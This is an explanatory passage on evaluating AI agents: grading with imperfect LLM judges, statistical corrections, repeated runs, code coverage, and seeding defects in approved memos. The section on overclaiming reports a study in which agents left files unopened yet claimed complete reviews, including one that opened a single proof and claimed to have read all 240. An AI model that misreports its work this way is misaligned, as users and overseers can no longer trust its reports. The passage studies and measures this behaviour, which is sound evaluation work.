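All-pass grading also multiplies the graders' mistakes. Suppose a memo really does meet all 60 criteria, and the judge wrongly fails 2% of met criteria, independently of each other. The probability that the memo passes is

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 30%

so about 70% of perfect memos would fail. The effect is much smaller with a short list of must-pass criteria:

| False-fail rate per criterion | Perfect memo passes 5 criteria | Perfect memo passes 60 criteria |
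|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99% | 89% |
| 2% | 90% | 30% |
| 6.8% | 70% | 1.5% |

The last row uses the rate Dücker and colleagues measured for their grader, Gandalf, with Gemini 3 Flash on banking tasks, so 2% is an optimistic assumption.

All-pass grading with an imperfect judge errs mostly by rejecting good work, because false passes on single criteria have much less effect than false fails. A memo with one real fault passes only if the judge misses that fault and wrongly fails none of the other 59 criteria. If the judge misses 10% of faults and wrongly fails 2% of met criteria, the memo's chance of passing is 0.10 × 0.98⁵⁹, or about 3%.

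This makes the Harvey scores hard to interpret. If Vals's judges wrongly failed 2% of the criteria an agent met, and these errors were independent, even a perfect agent would pass only about 30% of tasks with 60 criteria, barely more than the leader's 27.1%. Judges' errors probably cluster on difficult criteria, which would raise the perfect agent's score. But Vals doesn't report how often its judges are wrong, so we can't tell how much of the leader's 73% failure rate comes from the agent's own mistakes.

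Using several judges helps only if the developer combines their verdicts on each criterion before combining the criteria. Vals applies the all-pass rule to each judge separately and then averages the pass rates, so a perfect memo would still score 30% on average. *AsymmetryZero* instead takes a majority vote on each criterion first. With three judges and independent errors, this would lower the false-fail rate on each criterion from 2% to about 0.12%, and a perfect memo would pass 93% of the time. Real judges share some of their errors, so the actual gain would be smaller.

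Averaging scores instead of taking a vote causes a different problem, because one wrong verdict can make a complete submission fail. The scientific benchmark *FrontierChallenge* (2026) runs its judge three times on each criterion and averages the scores. A complete submission can then score slightly below 100, so the benchmark counts 99.9 as full completion. But if one of the three runs wrongly returns "not met" on a one-point criterion, the score falls to 99.67 and the submission fails.

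A person can also recheck the failures. If an agent meets 96% of a memo's 60 criteria, only two or three remain, which is few enough to check by hand. The developer should recheck every compared agent's results in the same way, and should include a sample of passes, because rechecking only failures can raise a score but never lower it. The person should also review ambiguous verdicts. *ShellBench* (2026) marks a run as unresolved if no criterion fails but the judge finds one ambiguous, and doesn't count the run as a pass.

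Grader errors compound the faults elsewhere in a test. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) suggests a rough heuristic for the combined effect, which is to multiply the shares of validity that remain after each fault. In a hypothetical example, a benchmark that loses 30% of its validity through badly chosen tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulated users and 25% through poor judging keeps 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%.

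### When one mistake fails several criteria

Suppose the audit agent overlooks that the manager approved invoice 1045 after payment. Its list of exceptions is then incomplete, its total is too low, and it may also underrate the weakness in the control. One mistake can therefore make the agent fail three criteria, and the developer has to decide how much that should lower the score.

One way to combine verdicts is to give no credit for anything that rests on a false claim. *JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for business research reports. A model turns a report into yes-or-no questions, some about factual claims and some about reasoning. A second system checks the claims on the web, and an LLM judge assesses the reasoning. If a conclusion depends on a claim whose verification score is below a threshold, the conclusion gets 0 whatever the judge's verdict. In one example, a report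 converted a price range of 999 to 1,199 Canadian dollars into about 730 to 875 US dollars. Current exchange rates gave a materially different result, so the report's justification of the price got 0.

*JADE* then multiplies the score for reasoning by the score for evidence, so a false claim lowers the overall score twice. Suppose a report has ten claims and ten conclusions of equal weight. One claim is false, and two otherwise sound conclusions depend on it. The evidence score is 90% and the reasoning score is 80%, which gives 72% overall. Without the rule about dependent conclusions, the report would score 90%.

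On 180 reports, *JADE*'s scores correlated at 0.858 with experts' scores, compared with 0.667 for a judge that scored each report as a whole. Most of this gain seems to come from the criteria that experts helped to write. A version that didn't verify the claims reached 0.844 and cost $0.057 per report instead of $0.126. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether voiding conclusions makes the scores more accurate.

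German examination law takes the opposite approach and forbids examiners to deduct points again for errors that follow from an earlier one. If the audit agent correctly adds up its own incomplete list, it gets the points for the total and loses points only for the missing invoice.

*JADE*'s rule is better for deciding whether someone can rely on a document, because a wrong total misleads the reader however the agent arrived at it. The German rule is better for comparing agents or finding out what to fix. Without the German rule, an agent that misreads one date can look worse than an agent that makes two unrelated mistakes. Under all-pass grading, the choice of rule doesn't affect whether the document passes, because the first mistake already fails it.

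A developer can support both uses by recording which criteria depend on which. *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of long professional projects, applies declared rules for these dependencies before it adds up the points. It also counts each criterion only once, even when the criterion covers several files.

### Correcting a pass rate for judge errors

If a developer knows how often a judge is wrong, simple algebra can correct the pass rate. Suppose an LLM judge decides whether each of a clinic's 1,000 replies is safe to send. A share θ of the replies is really safe. The judge passes a share F of the unsafe replies (false passes) and fails a share f of the safe ones (false fails). The share that it passes overall is

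p = θ(1 − f) + (1 − θ)F

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − F) / (1 − F − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

Suppose the judge passes 60% of the clinic's replies. Clinicians then label a separate set of 100 unsafe and 100 safe replies, and the judge wrongly passes 30 of the unsafe ones and wrongly fails 10 of the safe ones. The corrected rate is

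θ = (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 50%

With these error rates, the judge's pass rate is higher than the true share of safe replies when that share is below 75%, and lower when it is above 75%. If 90% of the replies were safe, the judge would pass only 84%.

The estimates of F and f are themselves uncertain. If n is the number of replies that the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled unsafe and safe replies, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

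[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ²f(1 − f)/m₁] / (1 − F − f)²

The 95% interval for the clinic runs from 39% to 60%, using Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustment. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 57% to 63% and exclude the corrected estimate. About three quarters of the variance comes from the 200 labels, so grading more replies with the judge would narrow the interval much less than labelling more replies by hand. Here the clinicians should label more unsafe replies than safe ones, because the judge's error rate on unsafe replies is less certain.

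The correction rests on several assumptions:

- The clinicians' labels are correct.
- The judge has the same two error rates on the new replies as on the labelled ones. A new agent may make subtler mistakes that the judge misses more often, so the clinic should label some of that agent's replies too.
- The judge is clearly better than chance. As F + f approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and small errors in the estimates become huge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can then widen sharply.

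The labelled set doesn't need the same mix of safe and unsafe replies as the test. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied this mix and found that the correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points. The paper's own method needed fewer human labels, but it was off by 14 points when 30% or 70% of the labelled cases were positive instead of about 51%.

The correction matters most for rare events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to an LLM judge that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. At these rates, the correction leaves an observed share of matches of 20% unchanged but lowers one of 5% to about 2%.

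It can't help when a judge reports no failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, the judge detected only about 20% of the failures. It reported none in one batch, and that result alone couldn't show how many the batch contained. If the clinic's judge reported none, the clinic would need people to read some of the replies.

For an all-pass score, the experts have to label whole memos as passing or failing, because F and f must describe the same kind of verdict as the pass rate. A developer can't safely calculate F and f from the error rates on single criteria, since those errors may cluster in the same memos.

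### How many runs are enough?

Even with a perfect judge, an agent's pass rate changes from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on 500 coding tasks. The same agent's pass rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be noise.

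*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole set, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed because random error shrinks only with the square root of that number. A developer with 50 tasks would need more runs than this or could detect only larger gains.

Some of the variation in scores comes from the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated complete runs three times and separately had its judge grade the same runs three times. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points for the complete runs and 0.8 to 0.95 points for the regrading. Three repeats give only a rough estimate, but regrading a few saved runs is an easy way to find out whether the agent or the judge is unstable.

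An average can also hide which tasks are unreliable. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. The developer should look first at those 16, since the agent can pass them but doesn't do so reliably.

If users need the agent to succeed every time, a better measure is the probability that it passes k runs in a row, which researchers write as pass^k. If the agent passed c of n runs on a task, the standard estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c passes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For example, an agent that passed 8 of 10 runs has an estimated chance of 56/120, or about 47%, of passing three in a row.

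For a dangerous failure, the clinic wants to see none at all. But if the true failure rate is r, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
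| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the agent answers the patient with chest pain correctly in all 30 runs, it could still give a dangerous answer to almost one such message in ten. In general, n runs with no detected failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, or about 3/(n × s) if the judge catches only a share s of the failures. With a judge that catches one failure in five, 300 such runs rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

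Running the same message 300 times also doesn't show how the agent handles other messages. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between repeated runs of one task from differences between tasks. For the clinic, 300 different messages about possible emergencies would be better evidence than 300 copies of one, if they resemble what patients write. If the agent fails once and the developer changes its instructions, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

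## How much a test suite really covers

Even 300 passes out of 300 are no evidence about a requirement that no assertion checks. Developers describe how much a suite checks as its coverage, but they use the word for several different things:

- Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run.
- Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests exercise. An `if`, for example, has two outcomes, true and false.
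- Requirement coverage is the share of professional requirements that have at least one assertion.
- Mutation score is the share of deliberately inserted code faults, called mutants, that make at least one test fail.

A suite can reach 100% line and branch coverage while its requirement coverage and mutation score are both zero.

### Running every line without checking anything

This five-line function is a simplified version of the audit of invoice approvals:

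```
def is_exception(amount, approved):
    exception = False
    if amount > 10000 and not approved:
        exception = True
    return exception
```

Suppose the only test calls it with invoice 1044, for $18,250, which nobody approved:

```
test "large invoice without approval":
    is_exception(18250, approved = False)
```

The call runs all five lines, so line coverage is 100%. But the test ignores the result and would also pass if the function returned the opposite. Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* that a suite can run every line without a single meaningful assertion.

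Mutation testing exposes the problem. A tool makes copies of the function, called mutants, with one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. Five mutants are enough here, each with one of these changes: `>` to `>=`, `and` to `or`, `not approved` to `approved`, the first `False` to `True`, or the later `True` to `False`.

| Tests | Lines run | Outcomes exercised | Requirements with an assertion | Mutants caught |
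|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1044, assert nothing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Call 1044 and 1042, assert nothing | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Assert that 1044 is an exception and 1042 is not | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Also assert that 1043 is not an exception | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 5 |

Invoice 1042 is above the $10,000 limit but approved. Invoice 1043 is for exactly $10,000, and only a test at that amount distinguishes `>` from `>=`.

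The function has four requirements. It must flag large invoices that lack approval or were approved after payment, and ignore large invoices approved before payment and any invoices at or below the limit. The last set of tests is perfect on three of the four measures, yet the function misses invoice 1045, which the manager approved two days after the company paid it. No line of the function compares dates, so there is no such line to run or mutate. Only comparing the tests with a separate list of requirements reveals the gap. That list can be incomplete too, so someone who didn't write the tests should draw it up.

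### Tests that language models write

Language models easily reach high line coverage. Al-Ahmad and colleagues had ten model configurations write tests from four prompts for 100 Python classes, which are units of code that group data with the functions that use it. This produced 4,000 test suites. Median line coverage was 100% for all 40 combinations of model and prompt, while the average mutation score ranged from 84.3% to 96.2%.

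Across the suites, the correlation between line coverage and mutation score was only 0.11. One reason is that nearly every suite had full line coverage, so the measure couldn't separate good suites from bad ones. Suites with more tests tended to catch a slightly smaller share of the mutants.

These figures include only the suites that ran. Many crashed or timed out. Depending on the combination, 7 to 84 of the 100 suites completed mutation testing, and the highest mutation score came from the combination where only 7 did. A developer who asks a model for tests should therefore first check how many of them run.

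Agents also write tests for themselves while they work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined the test files that five models from late 2025 wrote while fixing 500 reported problems in Python projects. The files contained about five statements that only print a value for each assertion (44,196 prints and 8,796 assertions). A print lets the agent look at a result, but it doesn't make the test fail if the result is wrong.

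Between 51.5% and 59.7% of each model's assertions required one exact value. Only 3.5% to 9.2% accepted a range or an approximate value, or expected a particular error. Exact checks are often right for code but too rigid for most documents, as with the lease memos.

Writing more tests didn't measurably help the agents solve problems. GPT-5.2 rarely created test files, so Chen and colleagues ran it again with an instruction to write at least one. It solved 359 of the 500 problems both times. Two other models, told not to write new test files, solved 13 and 9 fewer problems, differences that could easily be due to chance. These tests were temporary aids, so the result doesn't count against a permanent test suite. But it means a developer shouldn't take the number of tests an agent wrote as evidence that its work is correct.

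### Ten widely used agents

Line coverage is more informative when it is low, because a test can't catch a fault in a line it never runs. In October 2026, Xiong and colleagues measured the tests of ten popular open-source agents, focusing on the harness code that depends on the model's output. On average, this code makes up 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches, since it has to decide things like whether a tool call is valid and what to do after an error.

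| Agent | Main use | Lines run | Branches exercised | Inserted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | Coding | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | General tasks | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | Fixing software issues | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | Coding | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing software issues | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | Operating a web browser | 28% | 25% | 25% |
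| PR-Agent | Code review | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | Research reports | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average | | 44% | 41% | 34% |

Line coverage and mutation score rank these agents in almost the same order, with only SWE-agent and Browser Use changing places. Low coverage is therefore a good warning sign, but high coverage is only weak evidence that a test suite is thorough.

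None of the ten is a legal, medical or audit product, so the study can't show whether commercial products in those fields have better tests. GPT Researcher comes closest to an agent that writes memos, and its tests caught only 4% of the faults. A law firm buying an agent could reasonably ask the vendor for the same three figures.

The tests missed about 38% of the mutants because they never ran the code containing them. They ran the code containing another 26%, but no test failed. Overall, the tests caught a little over half of the mutants they reached. More tests would help with the first group, but the second needs better assertions.

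The researchers also sampled 700 decisions from this code. The tests exercised every outcome of 26% of them, some outcomes of 25% and none of 50%. To find out which decisions developers neglect, the researchers sorted them in three ways:

| Sorted by | Highest share fully tested | Lowest share fully tested |
|---|---|---|
| What the decision examines | The contents of tool calls, 43% | Free text from the model, 18% |
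| How it decides | By a policy rule, 50% | By a size or threshold, 19% |
| Its job in the harness | Handling tool calls, 38% | Controlling the agent's next step, 14% |

This is probably because a tool call has named fields and a limited set of valid values, so a developer can list the cases to test, which isn't possible for free text. Decisions about the next step often depend on what happened earlier in the run, which a test has to recreate first. The figure for policy rules is uncertain because the sample contained only 30 of them.

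For the clinic's agent, a rule that forbids sending a prescription without a doctor's approval would be fairly easy to test. A rule that requires the agent to hand the conversation to a nurse after two failed record lookups would be harder to test, because the test has to produce both failures in the right order. A developer may well leave out that test, although the patient depends on the rule just as much.

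### What the best-tested agent did differently

All ten agents use stand-ins for the model in their tests, so stand-ins alone don't explain Kimi Code's lead. Its developers also built reusable helpers that produce realistic model responses with all the fields the harness requires. Scripted models reproduce whole sequences of messages, and small local servers imitate outside services.

Suppose the clinic's harness requires every model response to include a message number, a patient number and an urgency label. If a test's scripted response lacks the patient number, the harness rejects the response, and the test never reaches the decision about alerting a clinician. With a helper that fills in the required fields, a developer can change only the urgency label and test each outcome in one line. OpenClaw's tests also contain many stand-ins but have no shared system for them, so developers have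 to rebuild much of this setup for each new case.

This comparison rests on reading the code of two agents, which differ in many other ways. An experiment with HarnessTester, a test generator that Xiong and colleagues built, gives stronger evidence. HarnessTester prompts a language model to follow the requirements that connect the parts of a harness, and lets the model look up the relevant definitions. With two hours per project, it raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points. A version without these instructions and lookups gained about half as much.

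The researchers then tried HarnessTester on 250 real faults that developers had already fixed, none of which the agents' own tests could detect. HarnessTester caught 43, the version without the extra support caught 15, and existing test generators caught 2. HarnessTester missed 83% of the faults even though the researchers told each tool which function or class contained the fault. A large gain in coverage can still leave most real faults undetected.

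On recent versions of the agents, HarnessTester found 88 faults that nobody had reported, and developers have confirmed 69 of them. One fault was in Browser Use, which is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets from its saved history but left them in when they were inside a nested list. A similar fault in a clinic's agent could leave patients' details in its logs.

### Coverage of the whole agent

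Code coverage doesn't measure how widely the tests exercise the model's choices. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes five measures for this. The values below are for an invented test of the clinic's agent:

| Measure | Definition | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used / tools available | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Decision paths | Different sequences of actions seen / estimated total | 12/18 = 0.67 |
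| States | 1 − e^(−n/λ), for n different states seen and λ expected | 1 − e^(−40/50) = 0.55 |
| Boundaries | Extreme tool inputs tested / all extreme inputs | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Models | Models tested / models the agent should support | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures, the fifth root of their product, which is 0.59 here. If any measure is zero, the overall score is also zero.

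Nobody knows the total number of paths, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If the tests produced d different paths, of which f₁ appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, then

estimated total = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

The clinic saw 12 paths, six of them once and three of them twice, so the estimated total is 12 + 6²/(2 × 3) = 18. Many paths that appear only once suggest there are more to find. If the next run takes a thirteenth path, the estimate rises to about 21 and path coverage drops from 67% to 61%. The drop in this case comes from better information and isn't a setback.

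AgentAssay also mutates the agent itself, for example by deleting an instruction from its prompt, removing a tool, replacing the model or shortening its context. Since an agent's results vary even without mutation, a mutant counts as caught only if it changes the test's verdict or shifts the results by more than chance would explain.

Bhardwaj argues that test suites with higher coverage on the five measures should catch more faults, but the experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation. The existing experiments cover only online shopping, customer support and code generation. The measures also don't reflect the quality of the finished work, so an agent could use every tool and follow every path and still write bad advice.

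### Agents that overstate what they reviewed

An agent's own report can also mislead readers about coverage. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five tasks that each required them to review between 100 and 519 files and write a short brief. The researchers compared each brief with the run's log, generously counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

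Twelve models completed 1,140 runs, and in 67.9% of them the agent left at least one file unopened. An LLM judge then sorted these incomplete reviews by what the agent told the user:

| What the agent told the user | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| It explicitly claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| It didn't mention the gap | 27.5% |
| It admitted that the review was incomplete | 19.6% |

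The reviews in the first two groups are misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. When the researchers repeated the judging eight times, the verdicts were unanimous for 91% of the incomplete runs. This is good evidence that the judge is consistent, but not that its verdicts are correct.

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to check 240 mathematical proofs. It left 219 of them unopened, missed all three errors the researchers had planted, and reported that it had "cross-checked the 240 lemma files". The judge classed this as an undisclosed gap because the agent didn't quite claim to have read them all. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and claimed to have read all 240 in full.

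Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted errors, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users at least knew about the gap.

Even the complete reviews missed a third of the errors, partly because an agent can open a file without reading all of it. In 18% of the runs that opened every file, the agent saw less than half of the lines. When the agent had seen all the lines needed to recognise an error, it reported the error 83% of the time, compared with 2% otherwise.

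In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to delegate parts of the work to other agents raised the share of errors reported from 50% to 70%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading about their remaining gaps rose from 81% to 94%.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, and warn against applying these rates to all agent work. An agent with the 19 documents of the Crestview deal may skip fewer of them. But if the agent reports that it reviewed all the contracts, code can easily check that at least one distinctive line from each contract appears in the log. A stricter test can require every line of each change-of-control clause to appear. Neither check shows that the agent understood the clause.

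### Seeding defects in an approved memo

A test suite can also look more complete than it is. Each of the nine issues in the Crestview rubric has several criteria, so the rubric covers 100% of the requirements its designers listed, but that figure doesn't show how many bad reports it would catch. A team can measure this by adapting mutation testing to documents, deliberately damaging a report while keeping the rubric the same. Aich and colleagues instead damaged rubrics to see whether software could diagnose them.

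1. Start with a report that a specialist has approved and that passes every assertion. If an LLM judge grades it, run the judge several times, or a random false fail may later look like a caught defect.
2. Make copies of the report and put one defect in each.
3. Have a second specialist confirm that each defect makes the report wrong.
4. Rerun all the assertions on every copy. A defect counts as caught if an assertion about it now fails, and passes again when the team restores the original text.
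5. Report the share caught separately for each kind of defect.

The last part of step 4 follows a check that Smyth and colleagues ran on the errors they planted. A model that saw only the relevant files had to report each error, then stop reporting it once the researchers had repaired it.

To drop the Pinnacle issue, the team has to delete its section, its entry in the timeline and its share of the total exposure, because an agent that had overlooked the contract would have left out all three. To change a sum, the team could replace $12 million with $21 million. A change to $12.1 million is within the criterion's 1% tolerance, so it shouldn't count as a defect unless the specialist thinks the tolerance is too wide. Similarly, to reverse a severity rating, the team should change "high" to "low" if the rubric also accepts "medium".

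A fourth useful kind is the overstated conclusion. For example, the "may" in "a court may treat the share sale as an assignment" might become "will" in the copy of the approved report. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that judges often overlook such edits.

Suppose a team makes 40 copies and gets these results:

| Defect | Copies | Some assertion covers it | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
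| Issue dropped | 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Sum changed | 12 | 9 | 9 | 75% |
| Severity rating reversed | 9 | 8 | 6 | 67% |
| Conclusion overstated | 10 | 4 | 2 | 20% |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 26 | 65% |

The total of 65% hides the most useful result, which is that the suite detects missing issues well and overstated conclusions badly. The third column shows what to repair. Ten defects escaped because no assertion covered them, like the mutants in code that no test ran. The other four escaped because the grader passed a criterion that the report no longer met. In numbers,

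share caught = share covered × share of covered defects caught = 30/40 × 26/30 = 65%

New criteria would help with the ten, whereas the four need a clearer criterion or a better grader.

Under a weighted sum, a report can pass even when a criterion catches a defect in it, so the team should also count how many of the 40 copies failed the whole test. If 15 failed, 11 of the 26 caught defects would still have reached the client, and the team should consider making more criteria must-pass.

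These catch rates are uncertain because they come from so few cases. If the suite catches 9 out of 9 dropped issues, it could still miss up to about 28% of them in the long run. If it catches 2 out of 10 overstated conclusions, its true catch rate for them could be anywhere from 6% to 51%.

Seeded defects may also be easier to catch than real ones. Xiong and colleagues used real faults from the agents' history because inserted ones may not represent them well, and a law firm can do the same by copying mistakes from past reports. Someone who hasn't seen the rubric should choose the remaining defects. After the team adds criteria for the defects it missed, it needs new defects to measure the improvement, because the added criteria were written to catch the old ones.

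The team should also make harmless edits, such as rewording a paragraph or swapping two sections. Without them, a suite that failed every report would get a perfect score. None of the studies above tried this procedure on a legal memo, so a team would have to find out for itself how well the results predict its agent's mistakes.

### A short coverage statement

A team could publish its results in a form like this, with invented figures except where they repeat the example above:

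The test suite for change-of-control reports has assertions for 58 of the 64 requirements on a list by a partner who did not write the tests. The other six concern tax and employee consents. In the harness code that depends on model output, the tests run 81% of lines, exercise 74% of decision outcomes and catch 62% of 300 inserted faults. The suite was also run on 40 versions of one approved report, each with one seeded defect. The assertions caught 9 of 9 dropped issues, 9 of 12 changed sums, 6 of 9 reversed ratings and 2 of 10 overstated conclusions. The whole test rejected 15 of these 40 reports, and 1 of 10 reports with harmless edits. The suite does not test asset sales, contracts in languages other than English, or legal issues missing from the partner's list. These results are valid for agent version 4.2, rubric version 7 and judge version 1.3.

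Each figure has its own denominator, so a reader can't mistake 81% of the lines for 81% of the legal requirements. The version numbers matter because a new judge may miss defects the old one caught, even if the rubric hasn't changed. The team can keep the 40 seeded reports and rerun them after each version change, and the specialists only need to do more work if the results differ.
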